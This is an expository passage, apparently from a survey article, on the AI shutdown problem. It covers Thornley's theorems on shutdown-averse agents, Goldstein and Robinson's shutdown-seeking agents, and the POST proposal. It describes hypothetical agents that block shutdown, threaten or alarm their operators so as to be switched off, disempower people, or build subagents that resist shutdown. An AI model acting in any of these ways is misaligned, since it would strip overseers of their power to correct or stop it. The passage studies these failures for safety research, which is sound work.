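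Suppose the agent prefers one of the unpressed lotteries to its counterpart, and therefore prefers U(Leave) to P(Leave). Better Chances implies that it prefers 0.9U(Leave) + 0.1P(Leave) to 0.5U(Leave) + 0.5P(Leave). The agent is indifferent between the first mixture and the lottery that Prevent gives, and the second mixture is the lottery that Leave gives. By Transitivity, it prefers Prevent's lottery to Leave's. By a parallel argument, it also prefers Prevent's lottery to Cause's. By Backward Induction, the agent identifies each action with its lottery, so it prefers Prevent to both other actions and reliably chooses it. Thornley calls such an agent shutdown-averse. If the agent instead prefers the pressed lotteries, the same steps imply that it chooses Cause, and it is shutdown-seeking.

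Much of this work is needed only because trajectories record what the agent did. If they did not, there would be one U and one P, and both lemmas would be unnecessary. Option Set Independence, Backward Induction and Better Chances would then be enough.

### Which agents the theorem covers

The proof uses Transitivity, one step of foresight and two consequences of Independence: Better Chances and Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. It does not use Completeness, Continuity or the full Independence axiom. Option Set Independence and Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation are not von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

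Thornley uses two consequences of Independence rather than Independence itself. This weakens the assumptions less than it appears to, because the two consequences can replace Independence in the proof of the representation theorem. An agent that satisfied them along with Completeness, Transitivity and Continuity would therefore maximize expected utility, so the theorem extends the earlier results only to agents that violate Completeness, Continuity or both.

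For instance, an agent might rank lotteries first by the chance that someone gets hurt, and by the expected number of discovered facts only when those chances are equal. This agent violates Continuity, since no number of facts makes up for any extra risk of injury. But if operation and shutdown are equally safe and operation yields more facts, the agent prefers to keep running and will choose Prevent.

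An agent with incomplete preferences might assess outcomes on two scales, facts discovered and money saved. Suppose it weakly prefers one lottery to another only when the first has at least as high an expected score on both scales. If operation has a higher expected score than shutdown on both, the agent will choose Prevent. Incomplete preferences therefore don't stop the agent from interfering with the button if it still has a preference between operation and shutdown.

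### An agent with a preferential gap

The result changes if the two scales rank operation and shutdown in opposite orders. Suppose operation scores 10 for facts and 4 for money, because running the agent is expensive, while shutdown scores 4 for facts and 10 for money. The agent now has a preferential gap between operation and shutdown. Prevent scores 9.4 for facts and 4.6 for money, Leave scores 7 for both, and Cause scores 4.6 for facts and 9.4 for money. No action is at least as good as another on both scales, so the agent has no preference among them.

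This follows for any agent that satisfies the six conditions, because Better Chances works in both directions. If the agent preferred Prevent's lottery to Leave's, then, by the first lemma and Transitivity, it would prefer a higher chance of U(Leave) to a lower one. Better Chances would then imply that it prefers U(Leave) to P(Leave), but the agent has a gap between those two. The same argument rules out every other preference among the three actions, and it also applies to an agent that is indifferent instead of having a gap.

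A gap therefore permits the agent to leave the button alone, but doesn't ensure that it will. No agent that satisfies the six conditions can prefer Leave to both alternatives. The chance of a press under Leave is always between the chances under the other two, so an agent with any preference about shutdown prefers one of them to Leave. If the agent has no such preference, all three options are permissible. It might then choose Leave out of habit or by a tie-breaking rule, but it might also choose at random.

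The problem is sharper if preferences are defined by behavior. In his work on incomplete preferences, Thornley says that an agent prefers X to Y exactly when it would reliably choose X over Y. By that definition, an agent that lacks a preference between Leave and Prevent does not reliably choose Leave over Prevent. An agent that did reliably choose Leave over both alternatives would prefer it to both, and so would have to violate at least one of the six conditions.

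With the probabilities above, an agent that chooses Prevent and Cause equally often makes the overall chance of a press half of 0.1 plus half of 0.9, which is 0.5, the same as if it had always chosen Leave. According to a reply in the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, this is still bad because the button exists so that people can choose whether to press it. An agent that blocks some presses people want and causes others they don't want has taken that choice away.

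Making manipulation reduce the agent's results does not necessarily solve this, though it takes us outside the theorem's setting. If trying to prevent the press reduces the facts discovered in operation from 10 to 9, Prevent scores 8.5 for facts and 4.6 for money. Leave still scores 7 for both, so the agent still has no preference between them. If the agent were indifferent between the two options, any loss from manipulation would make it prefer Leave. A preferential gap can persist despite small losses, so an agent with a gap needs some further condition to make it reliably choose Leave.

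### Giving up Backward Induction or Transitivity

An agent with a preference about shutdown will manipulate its button if it satisfies all six conditions, so engineers might try to build an agent that violates one of them. Thornley sees little promise in giving up Backward Induction. An agent that did not think even one timestep ahead would not connect any of its actions with their effects, including Prevent with its effect on the button, so it is hard to see how the agent could be useful.

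An agent's foresight could conceivably fail more selectively, so that it plans well about everything except its own shutdown. Armstrong's utility indifference had a similar effect by other means, and it left the agent with no reason to make its machinery obey shutdown commands. An agent that leaves shutdown out of its plans might likewise fail to make its machinery obey them.

Thornley has a different doubt about Transitivity. He accepts that engineers might be able to train a useful agent that violates it, but finds it hard to see how the violation would keep the agent shutdownable. An agent with circular preferences about cars, like the car buyer's, could still prefer operation to shutdown, and its preferences about cars would not stop it from choosing Prevent. The violation would help only if it occurred at a particular point in the proof, where the agent prefers 0.9U(Leave) + 0.1P(Leave)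 to what Leave gives and is indifferent between that mixture and what Prevent gives, but does not prefer Prevent to Leave.

It would be strange to aim for that pattern, because the agent would be indifferent to whether it had interfered with the button, yet refuse to interfere whenever it had something to gain. If engineers can train an agent to refuse, they could more simply train it to disprefer interference itself, which violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley calls this a natural candidate, though he doubts that such an aversion could be made reliable enough. He is equally doubtful that violating Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries would help, since the proof uses that condition for much the same purpose as Transitivity. He regards Better Chances as a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty.

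### Accepting an agent that seeks shutdown

The proof treats preventing and causing a press symmetrically, but the consequences can differ greatly. An agent that wants to keep running may use whatever abilities it has against the people trying to stop it, whereas one that wants to shut down will simply press its own button if it can reach it. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building agents of the second kind, with shutdown as their only final goal.

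Such an agent is useful only if something keeps it from simply pressing its button. Suppose people lock the button in a safe that can be broken into only by cracking cryptographic codes, and offer to open it once the agent has done enough work. As long as the agent can't break the lock, its best route to shutdown is to do the work. If it learns to hack, it will open the safe and shut itself down instead of using the skill against people. The goal acts as a tripwire for a dangerous ability. Similarly, if the shutdown protocol were on a website, an agent that wasn't supposed to have internet access would shut itself down if it got online.

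Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it as reducing the agent's computation below some threshold and train the agent by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button. They acknowledge that the agent might learn to value pressing the button rather than being shut down. The agent would then have a reason to disconnect the button, so that it could keep running after pressing it.

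Goldstein and Robinson also make an argument about what they call entrenchment. An agent that aims to make at least a thousand paperclips may make them and still not be completely certain that it has succeeded. It then has a reason to make more, count them again and acquire resources to guard against error, and it never reaches a point where it can stop. Goldstein and Robinson assume an expected-utility maximizer, but Better Chances is enough to produce this incentive if the agent cares about nothing else, since the agent then prefers even a slightly higher chance of success. An agent that has shut down can't do any of this. It also can't wrongly believe that it has shut down permanently, because it would have to be running to believe anything.

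An agent could still entrench itself before trying to shut down. If it feared that people would stop it and never let it try again, it might want to disempower them first. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would usually be less reliable than just trying to shut down, because people could resist being disempowered.

The main objection, raised by Soares and colleagues, is that the agent will manipulate people into shutting it down. Suppose the agent cares only about whether it eventually shuts down. If finishing its work gives a 90 percent chance of shutdown and threatening its operators gives a 95 percent chance, Better Chances leads it to threaten them. The proposal works only if the environment makes useful work at least as likely to lead to shutdown as any harmful alternative the agent can find.

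Goldstein and Robinson accept that this is difficult but think a failure would be safe. In their example, an agent that is supposed to produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones so that people will turn it off. The operators turn it off and know what to change in the next version. They could also respond to misbehavior with a slow shutdown, which leaves the agent with too little computing power to continue manipulating anyone but does not fully satisfy its goal. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the objection would be decisive only if nobody could design an environment that works.

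This is convincing for disturbing pictures, but much less so when the most effective way to alarm people is to cause a disaster. Operators can learn from such a failure only after the harm is done. The tripwire works well if a newly capable agent can reach its button directly, but poorly if its new abilities only make it better at frightening the people who control the button.

A shutdown-seeking agent may also fail to be corrigible in the wider sense. Goldstein and Robinson note that it might resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, since losing that goal would make it less likely to shut down. It might also build other agents that do not seek shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson reply that it has the same reasons as human designers to make its subagents safe. But an agent that cares only about its own shutdown needs its subagents to be safe only insofar as they could delay that shutdown,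 and has no reason to care what they do afterwards.

Goldstein and Robinson recognize that firms may prefer less safe systems if shutdown-seeking ones are too hard to put to work. They suggest using shutdown-seeking agents to test the development process, then giving deployed agents other goals. They acknowledge that this gives up the tripwire in deployment. The proposal may also bring back the original problem, because an agent with another goal may prefer operation to shutdown, and it will then choose Prevent if it satisfies the six conditions.

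## Why indifference about shutdown does not last: completeness and transitivity

Under the conditions of the First Theorem, an agent with no preference between operation and shutdown has no reason to touch its button, so engineers might try to build an agent that is indifferent between the two. Two further theorems by Thornley make this difficult. According to the Second Theorem, an agent with complete and transitive preferences can be indifferent about shutdown only in special cases, which become rarer as the agent distinguishes more finely between good and bad results. According to the Third Theorem, such an agent will sometimes give up good results to control whether someone presses the button.

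### Why a small improvement ends indifference

The Second Theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Suppose an agent that satisfies all three lacks a preference between lotteries X and Y. Then:

1. If it prefers some lottery X⁺ to X, it also prefers X⁺ to Y.
2. If it prefers X to some lottery X⁻, it also prefers Y to X⁻.
3. If it prefers some lottery Y⁺ to Y, it also prefers Y⁺ to X.
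4. If it prefers Y to some lottery Y⁻, it also prefers X to Y⁻.

Completeness rules out a preferential gap between X and Y, so the agent must be indifferent, which means that it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to X. Now suppose that it strictly prefers X⁺ to X. Since it also weakly prefers X to Y, it weakly prefers X⁺ to Y by Transitivity. If it also weakly preferred Y to X⁺, then Transitivity would imply that it weakly prefers X to X⁺, which contradicts its strict preference for X⁺ over X. The agent therefore strictly prefers X⁺ to Y. The same reasoning, with X and Y swapped or the direction reversed, proves the other three claims. Option Set Independence allows the proof to compare the lotteries two at a time, regardless of what else is available.

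### Thirty-six pairs of lives

Thornley illustrates the theorem with an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer, at least when it compares lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them.

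Suppose the agent has no preference between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 4. By the theorem, it prefers a long life with 5 facts to that short life, and prefers that short life to a long life with 3. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life, and since there are only six short lives, there can be at most six ties. An agent that cares only about the number of facts reaches this maximum. The table shows which life it prefers in each pair.

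| | Long, 0 facts | Long, 1 | Long, 2 | Long, 3 | Long, 4 | Long, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 0 facts | tie | long | long | long | long | long |
| Short, 1 | short | tie | long | long | long | long |
| Short, 2 | short | short | tie | long | long | long |
| Short, 3 | short | short | short | tie | long | long |
| Short, 4 | short | short | short | short | tie | long |
| Short, 5 | short | short | short | short | short | tie |

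Suppose this agent has discovered 3 facts when it learns that someone may press the button. It is indifferent about the press only if it expects to discover nothing more. If it expects even one more fact, it prefers the long life, and by the First Theorem it will choose Prevent. Changing which lives the agent considers equally good does not help. If running costs made a long life with 4 facts only as good as a short life with 3, the agent would be indifferent when it expected one more fact, but it would choose Cause when it expected none.

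The share of ties falls as the agent distinguishes more outcomes. If it can discover anywhere from 0 to 100 facts, there are 10,201 pairs and at most 101 ties, just under 1 percent. An agent that cares only whether it discovers anything can lack a preference in 26 of the original 36 pairs, but it has no reason to look for a second fact. Thornley describes this as a trade-off between discrimination and shutdownability.

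He also admits that the example is more precise than it needs to be. A useful agent need not always prefer more facts, as long as it usually does. Such an agent will still have many preferences between short and long lives, though we can no longer count them exactly. The figure of 30 out of 36 is also not the probability that an agent will interfere with its button, since that depends on which pairs it actually faces.

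Armstrong's correcting term avoids the theorem by violating Option Set Independence, so that the tie moves with the agent's prospects.

### Giving up facts to control the button

The First Theorem assumes that manipulating the button uses no resources. In practice it takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goal, so an agent with a weak preference about shutdown might leave the button alone to save them. The Third Theorem is about how far we can rely on this.

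Thornley assumes that a number, which he calls a utility, measures how far the agent achieves its goal at each timestep. For the fact-discovering agent, this utility is the number of facts it discovers at that timestep. The list ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ describes a life in which the agent discovers 6 facts at the first timestep and 2 at the second, and someone presses the button at the third. These utilities are not the ones in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, and Thornley does not assume that the agent adds them up or maximizes their expectation.

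Such a list adequately describes a trajectory only if nothing else about the trajectory matters to the agent. Thornley therefore assumes Pareto Indifference, the condition that the agent is indifferent between any two trajectories that have the same utility at every timestep and in which someone presses the button at the same timestep.

The theorem also requires Minimal Patience, which says that in at least one case the agent is willing to accept less utility now for more later, and unwilling to take more now for less later. This is much weaker than perfect patience, which would make the agent indifferent between lists that contain the same utilities in a different order, such as ⟨1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown⟩. An agent that violated Minimal Patience would always maximize its utility at the next timestep and ignore the rest. Since each new action starts a new timestep,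 Thornley expects that such an agent would be of little use.

The following four lives illustrate the proof. In the first three, the agent runs for two timesteps and shuts down at the third. In Stop, someone presses the button at the second timestep.

| Life | Facts at timestep 1 | Facts at timestep 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 10 | 35 |
| Steady | 20 | 20 |
| Rush | 30 | 5 |
| Stop | 20 | shutdown |

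Suppose the agent is patient enough to prefer Invest to Steady and Steady to Rush. Completeness leaves three possibilities for how it ranks Steady and Stop:

- It prefers Steady to Stop. By Transitivity, it then prefers Invest to Stop, so it is willing to give up 10 facts at the first timestep to avoid shutdown at the second.
- It prefers Stop to Steady. By Transitivity, it then prefers Stop to Rush, so it is willing to give up 10 facts at the first timestep to be shut down at the second.
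- It is indifferent between them. It then prefers Invest to Stop and Stop to Rush, so it is willing to make both sacrifices.

The third possibility is the worst for anyone hoping to make the agent safe through indifference. Even if engineers make the agent exactly indifferent between Steady and Stop, it will accept a loss to avoid shutdown when the alternative is Invest, and a loss to cause shutdown when the alternative is Rush.

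In the general version, a, b and c are sequences of utilities, which may be empty, and i and j are utilities at single timesteps. The agent satisfies Patience for a given case if it prefers

⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ to ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, and

⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ to ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩.

Here e is the early sacrifice, ke is the later gain that makes it worthwhile, and le is the later loss that makes an early gain of e not worth taking. In the table, e is 10, and k and l are both 1.5. The Third Theorem states that, if an agent satisfies Option Set Independence, Pareto Indifference, Completeness and Transitivity, then in every case for which it satisfies Patience, it prefers

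⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ to ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩, or

⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩ to ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩,

or both.

The theorem does not imply that the agent would give up 10 facts just to get Steady instead of Stop. Choosing Invest over Stop avoids shutdown, but it also lets the agent discover 35 facts at the second timestep, compared with 20 in Steady. An agent that only slightly prefers Steady to Stop might refuse to give up 10 facts for those 20. Thornley's interpretation, that useful agents will often spend resources to influence whether the button is pressed, therefore depends on how much they could achieve by continuing to run.

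In Thornley's example, the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second timestep than 50 at the first, which he considers a low standard of usefulness. It therefore prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. Suppose it also doesn't care about one extra timestep in which it discovers nothing, so it is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. To discover 101 facts later, it would therefore spend all the resources it could have used to discover 50 now on preventing the shutdown button from being pressed.

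This example does not need Completeness, because Thornley assumes that the agent is indifferent to the idle timestep. An agent with a preferential gap there instead could be just as patient and have no preference between ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩.

### Patience and shutdownability

The more patient an agent is, the larger the early sacrifice it will make for a later gain of a given size, including sacrifices that give it control over the button.

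Suppose the agent values a fact at the next timestep as much as d facts now, and places no value on an idle timestep. If preventing a press would let it discover 101 facts at the next timestep, it will give up any number of facts below 101d to do so. That means up to 50 facts if d is 0.5 and up to 10 if d is 0.1. If it also expected to discover 101 facts at every later timestep, the limit would rise to 101d/(1 − d), which is about 11 facts when d is 0.1, 101 when d is 0.5 and 909 when d is 0.9.

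One response is to train impatient agents by giving them higher reward for early discoveries than for late ones. Thornley considers this promising, but the same impatience makes the agent less useful. An agent with a discount factor d of 0.1 will not give up 11 facts now to discover 101 at the next timestep, whether that requires keeping its button unpressed or building an instrument. Making the agent patient enough to build the instrument also makes it willing to give up more facts to keep the button unpressed.

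Thornley's question is whether people can always make manipulation require a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make. A capable agent would probably look for methods that sacrifice little, and people would have to raise the sacrifice involved in every one of them. This might work for an agent with modest prospects, but it becomes harder as the agent becomes more patient and can achieve more by continuing to run.

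### Independence and Continuity play no part

The proofs of the Second and Third Theorems don't use Independence or Continuity. The Second compares whole lotteries without mixing them, and the Third compares single trajectories, which involve no probabilities. Both theorems therefore still apply to an agent that switches its preference in Allais's example, or one that ranks lives first by the number of injuries and uses facts only to break ties, if the agent meets their conditions.

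But the Second Theorem shows only that the agent has preferences. To show that the agent will act on them, Thornley combines it with the First Theorem, whose conditions include Better Chances and Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. An agent that meets the conditions of both theorems and also satisfies Continuity maximizes expected utility, so the only agents the combined argument adds to the result of Soares and colleagues are those that violate Continuity.

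The Third Theorem does not depend on the First, but it applies only when the agent knows which life each choice will lead to. If an attempt at manipulation might fail, the agent is choosing between lotteries, and the proof requires a further condition such as Better Chances.

### Where the proofs stop without Completeness

In the Second Theorem, Completeness implies that an agent with no preference between X and Y is indifferent between them. Without Completeness, the agent may instead have a preferential gap between X and Y. It then need not weakly prefer X to Y, so its preference for X⁺ over X does not imply a preference between X⁺ and Y. In the Third Theorem, Completeness limits the possible relations between Steady and Stop to three. Without it, there is a fourth possibility, a preferential gap, which the proof does not cover.

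The theorems need Completeness, because an agent that violates it can satisfy all their other conditions and avoid both conclusions. One such agent ranks lives of the same length by their total number of facts and has a preferential gap between any two lives of different length. It lacks a preference in all 36 pairs. Its preferences are transitive, since no chain of weak preferences leads from one length to another. The agent is also patient, because Invest has 45 facts in total, Steady 40 and Rush 35. But it has no preference between any of these lives and Stop, so its patience does not commit it to sacrifice anything to influence whether the button is pressed. Thornley calls this pattern Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Thorstad objects that such an agent has no preference for a longer life even when it could achieve more by running longer.

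As with the First Theorem, incomplete preferences help only if the gaps lie between operation and shutdown. Those gaps must also persist under large improvements, not just small ones. Suppose the agent prefers more facts within each length, but prefers a life of one length to a life of the other only when it contains at least two more facts. These preferences are transitive but leave the agent with no preference in only 16 of the 36 pairs. In the other 20, it still has a reason to interfere with its button. An agent that has discovered 3 facts would have no preference about the press if it expected to discover one more, but would choose Prevent if it expected to discover two more.

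### Giving up Transitivity instead

An agent with complete preferences can make the same choices as the agent that compares only lives of the same length. Suppose it prefers more facts to fewer within each length, and is indifferent between every short life and every long one. It is then indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 4, and also between that short life and a long life with 5, but it prefers the long life with 5 to the one with 4. These preferences violate Transitivity, as do those of the coffee drinker who can't taste the difference one lump of sugar makes.

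Both proofs now fail one step later. In the Second Theorem, Completeness still implies that the agent is indifferent between X and Y, but its preference for X⁺ over X no longer implies that it prefers X⁺ to Y. In the Third Theorem, the agent can prefer Invest to Steady and be indifferent between Steady and Stop without preferring Invest to Stop.

The theorems therefore imply that if Option Set Independence holds, and an agent lacks a preference both between X and Y and between X and an improved Y, then its preferences violate Completeness or Transitivity. We cannot tell which from its choices, because we can take any agent with transitive but incomplete preferences and reclassify all its preferential gaps as indifference. This makes its preferences complete and leaves its strict preferences unchanged. But if any gap persisted when one of the options was improved, its preferences are no longer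 transitive.

Choices from larger sets of options don't necessarily distinguish the two. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, assumes that an agent rules out any option to which it prefers another available option, then chooses at random among the rest. This rule depends only on strict preferences, so it predicts the same behavior under either description. Evidence about how the agent represents its options internally might distinguish the two descriptions, but the theorems do not model that.

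The answer also depends on how we define indifference. In his 2024 paper, Thornley defines it through weak preference, which allows indifference to be intransitive. In his 2025 paper, he defines it as a lack of preference that passes the small-improvement test, so any lack of preference that fails the test is a preferential gap. By the 2025 definition, the agent above has incomplete preferences.

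Under this definition, the Second Theorem's four claims are part of the meaning of indifference, so they follow from Completeness without Transitivity. Transitivity now excludes only an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z. The choice of definition matters little to engineers, since it changes neither what the agent does nor how they would train it. The usual worry about such preferences also remains. Under either definition, the agent may swap a long life with 5 facts for a short life with 3, and then swap that for a long life with 4, without preferring the life it gives up in either swap.

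In the 2024 paper, Thornley doubted that violating Transitivity could keep an agent shutdownable because he was considering Transitivity's role in the First Theorem. In the Second Theorem, intransitive indifference works just as well as a preferential gap, because it allows the same pattern of choice.

Other violations of Transitivity do not help. Suppose the agent is indifferent between X and Y and prefers X⁺ to X. If its preferences are complete but not transitive, it may be indifferent between X⁺ and Y, or it may prefer Y to X⁺. Both violate the theorem's conclusion, but a preference for Y gives the agent a reason to influence the button in the opposite direction.

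The same is true of agents whose strict preferences form a cycle. Suppose an agent prefers a long life with 5 facts to a long life with 4, the long life with 4 to a short life with 3, and the short life with 3 to the long life with 5. Once it has discovered 3 facts, it prefers to keep running if it expects one more and to shut down if it expects two more, so it is never neutral. The First Theorem assumes Transitivity, so it does not formally cover this agent. But the short version of the argument, which ignores the record of the agent's own actions, does not need Transitivity. That version implies that the agent chooses Prevent when it expects one more fact and Cause when it expects two.

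A cycle in the agent's preferences can reduce how much it will sacrifice to avoid shutdown. For example, it might prefer Invest to Steady, Steady to Stop, and Stop to Invest. It would then not give up 10 facts to avoid shutdown in the way the Third Theorem describes. But it would still prefer Steady to Stop, so it would have a reason to prevent the button press whenever doing so required no sacrifice.

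Thornley expects competent agents to avoid cycles by default, and Acyclicity is one of the conditions he uses to derive how agents that satisfy POST behave. Cycles can also leave an agent with nothing to choose, because Thornley's rule is that an agent never takes an action when it prefers another available one. If all three lives in the example are available, the agent prefers some other life to each of them, so the rule excludes all three.

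## Completeness relaxed: agents that do not rank lives of different length

The Second Theorem does not apply to an agent that satisfies POST, because improving either a short life or a long one never makes the agent prefer one to the other. Thornley proposes training artificial agents to satisfy POST as a third line of defense, in case engineers fail both to align an agent fully with what people want and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Those two aims depend on complicated human preferences. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by pleasing the user does not. POST depends on whether two lives have the same length, which is much easier to check.

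### Preference as a pattern of choice

The proposal uses Thornley's behavioral definition of preference, under which an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random. This excludes agents that stick with the status quo when they have no preference. POST has two clauses:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

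Neither clause specifies what the agent wants. Thornley uses an agent that ranks lives of the same length by how many paperclips they contain to test whether POST keeps a badly misaligned agent shutdownable. A second example, an agent that ranks them by how much money they put in the user's bank account, is used to test whether an agent with POST can be useful.

Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between two definite lengths of life. This is his reply to the worry that an agent that chooses at random between lives of different length will sometimes resist shutdown. Resisting might give the agent a 99 percent chance of a long life and allowing shutdown a 1 percent chance, but both lengths remain possible either way. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. He considers it incompatible with competence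 to give any length zero probability, because the agent could then never change its mind about that length by conditioning on new evidence, and might bet against it on any terms.

### From trajectories to lotteries

The argument therefore has to extend POST from trajectories to lotteries. Thornley's next claim is that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. He derives it from POST and three further conditions:

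- Negative Dominance: if the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, it prefers some possible trajectory of X to some possible trajectory of Y.
- Acyclicity: the agent's preferences never form a cycle.
- Non-Arbitrariness: if the agent has any preference between lotteries whose lengths overlap only partly, then it also prefers one option to another whenever the first is very likely to give it a preferred life and certain not to give it a dispreferred one.

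If two lotteries have no length in common, POST and Negative Dominance together rule out a preference between them. For lotteries whose lengths partly overlap, Thornley constructs a cycle. The table shows what six options would earn in three equally likely states of the world. To keep the example short, suppose that a probability of 2/3 counts as "very likely".

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
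|---|---|---|---|
| A | short, $3 | short, $3 | short, $3 |
| B | short, $2 | short, $2 | long, $5 |
| C | short, $1 | long, $4 | long, $4 |
| D | long, $3 | long, $3 | long, $3 |
| E | short, $5 | long, $2 | long, $2 |
| F | short, $4 | short, $4 | long, $1 |

Each option gives a better life than the next in two states and a life of a different length in the third, and F compares with A in the same way. If the agent had any preference between partly overlapping lotteries, Non-Arbitrariness would make it prefer A to B, B to C and so on back to A, which would violate Acyclicity. Adding more states gives the same result for stricter readings of "very likely".

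### Refusing to pay for a different length

The argument relies most on the next condition, which Thornley calls If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to decide which flavor you get, and you have no preference between any of the flavors. You would not pay the server a dollar to make one flavor more likely. In general, if an agent has no preference between the possible results of a lottery, it prefers that lottery to one that changes their probabilities, makes at least one result worse and makes none better.

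This leads to Neutrality, the condition that the agent never accepts a worse lottery at one length, without a better one at another, to shift probability between lengths. Take two lotteries, X and Y, and divide each into same-length lotteries, one for each length of life. The agent has no preference between the parts of X, because they differ in length. If X is at least as good as Y at every length and better for at least one, choosing Y would violate Neutrality, so the agent prefers X.

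Suppose an agent can allow or resist shutdown, with these results:

| | Chance of a short life | Value if short | Chance of a long life | Value if long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 4 | 10% | 10 |
| Resist | 10% | 3 | 90% | 9 |

An ordinary expected-utility maximizer resists shutdown because resisting has an expected utility of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4, while allowing shutdown has one of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6. A neutral agent compares the two options separately for each length of life. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it 4 rather than 3 in a short life and 10 rather than 9 in a long one, and it places no value on the higher chance of a long life that resisting would bring.

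Incomplete preferences do not guarantee this result. The earlier agent that scores outcomes separately for facts and money also has preferential gaps, but it has no preference between leaving the button alone and giving up a fact to make a press less likely. It satisfies Independence but violates the condition on costly shifts.

Thornley gives two reasons to expect competent agents to satisfy the condition. First, it would be strange to let the wheel choose when you could pick a flavor yourself, but bribe the server when you couldn't. Second, training should discourage such bribes. If an agent takes either of two identical cups of coffee at random, bribing the barista to hand it the right-hand one wastes the user's money. But the user doesn't care which cup the agent gets, whereas people often care how long a useful agent runs. Ordinary training might therefore reward an agent for spending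 resources to stay on, so the coffee example is weak evidence about shutdown.

The agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one. It therefore never resists shutdown if, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for every length of life and better for at least one. He expects this condition to hold almost always, because resisting takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goals.

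One exception is accidental resistance. A paperclip agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Several independent shutdown mechanisms would protect against this. The agent might also build new agents that resist shutdown. Thornley points out that exact copies of a neutral agent are also neutral, and that making capable agents with different preferences would require training that people could watch for. But a reply in the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST itself gives no guarantee here, since the agent will build others if that looks good enough for every possible length of life.

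### Adding up the lengths

Neutrality does not settle every choice. Suppose the bank-balance agent can either earn $1 now and nothing later, or earn nothing now and $3 at the second timestep if it is still running. The first option is better in a short life and the second in a long one, so Neutrality is silent. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. For same-length lotteries X and Y with finitely many possible lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

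u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … > u₁(Y₁) + u₂(Y₂) + …

Here X₁ is what X gives if the agent's life has the first possible length, u₁ measures utility for lives of that length, and so on. The formula does not include the probabilities of the lengths. If a dollar counts equally in both lengths, investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

In the shutdown example, allowing shutdown scores 14 and resisting it scores 12. Dividing by the number of lengths gives averages of 7 and 6, so the ranking is the same. The lengths need not have equal weight, because designers can choose the scale of each utility function. If short lives have weight w and long lives 1 − w, allowing shutdown scores 1 higher for any w. In the investment example the weights matter, since the agent invests only if w is below 2/3. Neutrality+ requires the weights to stay the same whatever the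 agent does.

The derivation first assumes the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms for lotteries over lives of a single length, which gives a utility function for each length. To put these functions on a common scale, Thornley uses a method inspired by Frank Ramsey. The lottery Early gives a 50-50 chance of a short life that earns $1 or a long life that earns nothing. The lottery Late has the same odds, but the long life earns the $1 and the short life earns nothing. If designers train the agent to be indifferent between Early and Late, a dollar counts equally in short and long lives.

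The rest of the proof moves utility between lives of different length. The investment is worth 0 in a short life and 3 in a long one, written (0, 3), and taking the money now is worth (1, 1). By Neutrality, the agent prefers (0, 3) to an even lottery worth (0, 2.5). Because of the common scale, it is indifferent between that lottery and one worth (1.25, 1.25). By Neutrality again, it prefers the second lottery to (1, 1). By Transitivity, it therefore prefers investing to taking the money now.

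With more than two lengths, the proof also needs a version of Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. Under this condition, if X and Y give each length the same probability, the agent is indifferent between them exactly when it is indifferent between their mixtures with any third lottery Z. This is too strong because it can conflict with Neutrality+. Suppose we mix Early and Late half-and-half with a short life that earns nothing. The condition requires the agent to be indifferent between the two mixtures. But only a third of the short lives in the first mixture earn $1, while every long life in the second still does. The mixtures score 1/3 and 1, so Neutrality+ requires a preference for the second. The proof of Neutrality+ still works because it uses the condition only when Z contains none of the lengths in X and Y, and mixing in lives of other lengths causes no conflict.

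Neutrality+ can also favor resisting shutdown. In another of Thornley's examples, allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip in a short life and 3 in a long one. Resisting yields 0 in a short life and 10 in a long one, where the agent would take its survival as evidence that it is powerful enough to make many paperclips. If both lengths get equal weight, the agent resists, because the total is 10 for resisting and 4 for allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would be unlikely to succeed. This reply depends on what the agent believes about its own power.

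### Incomplete preferences that look complete

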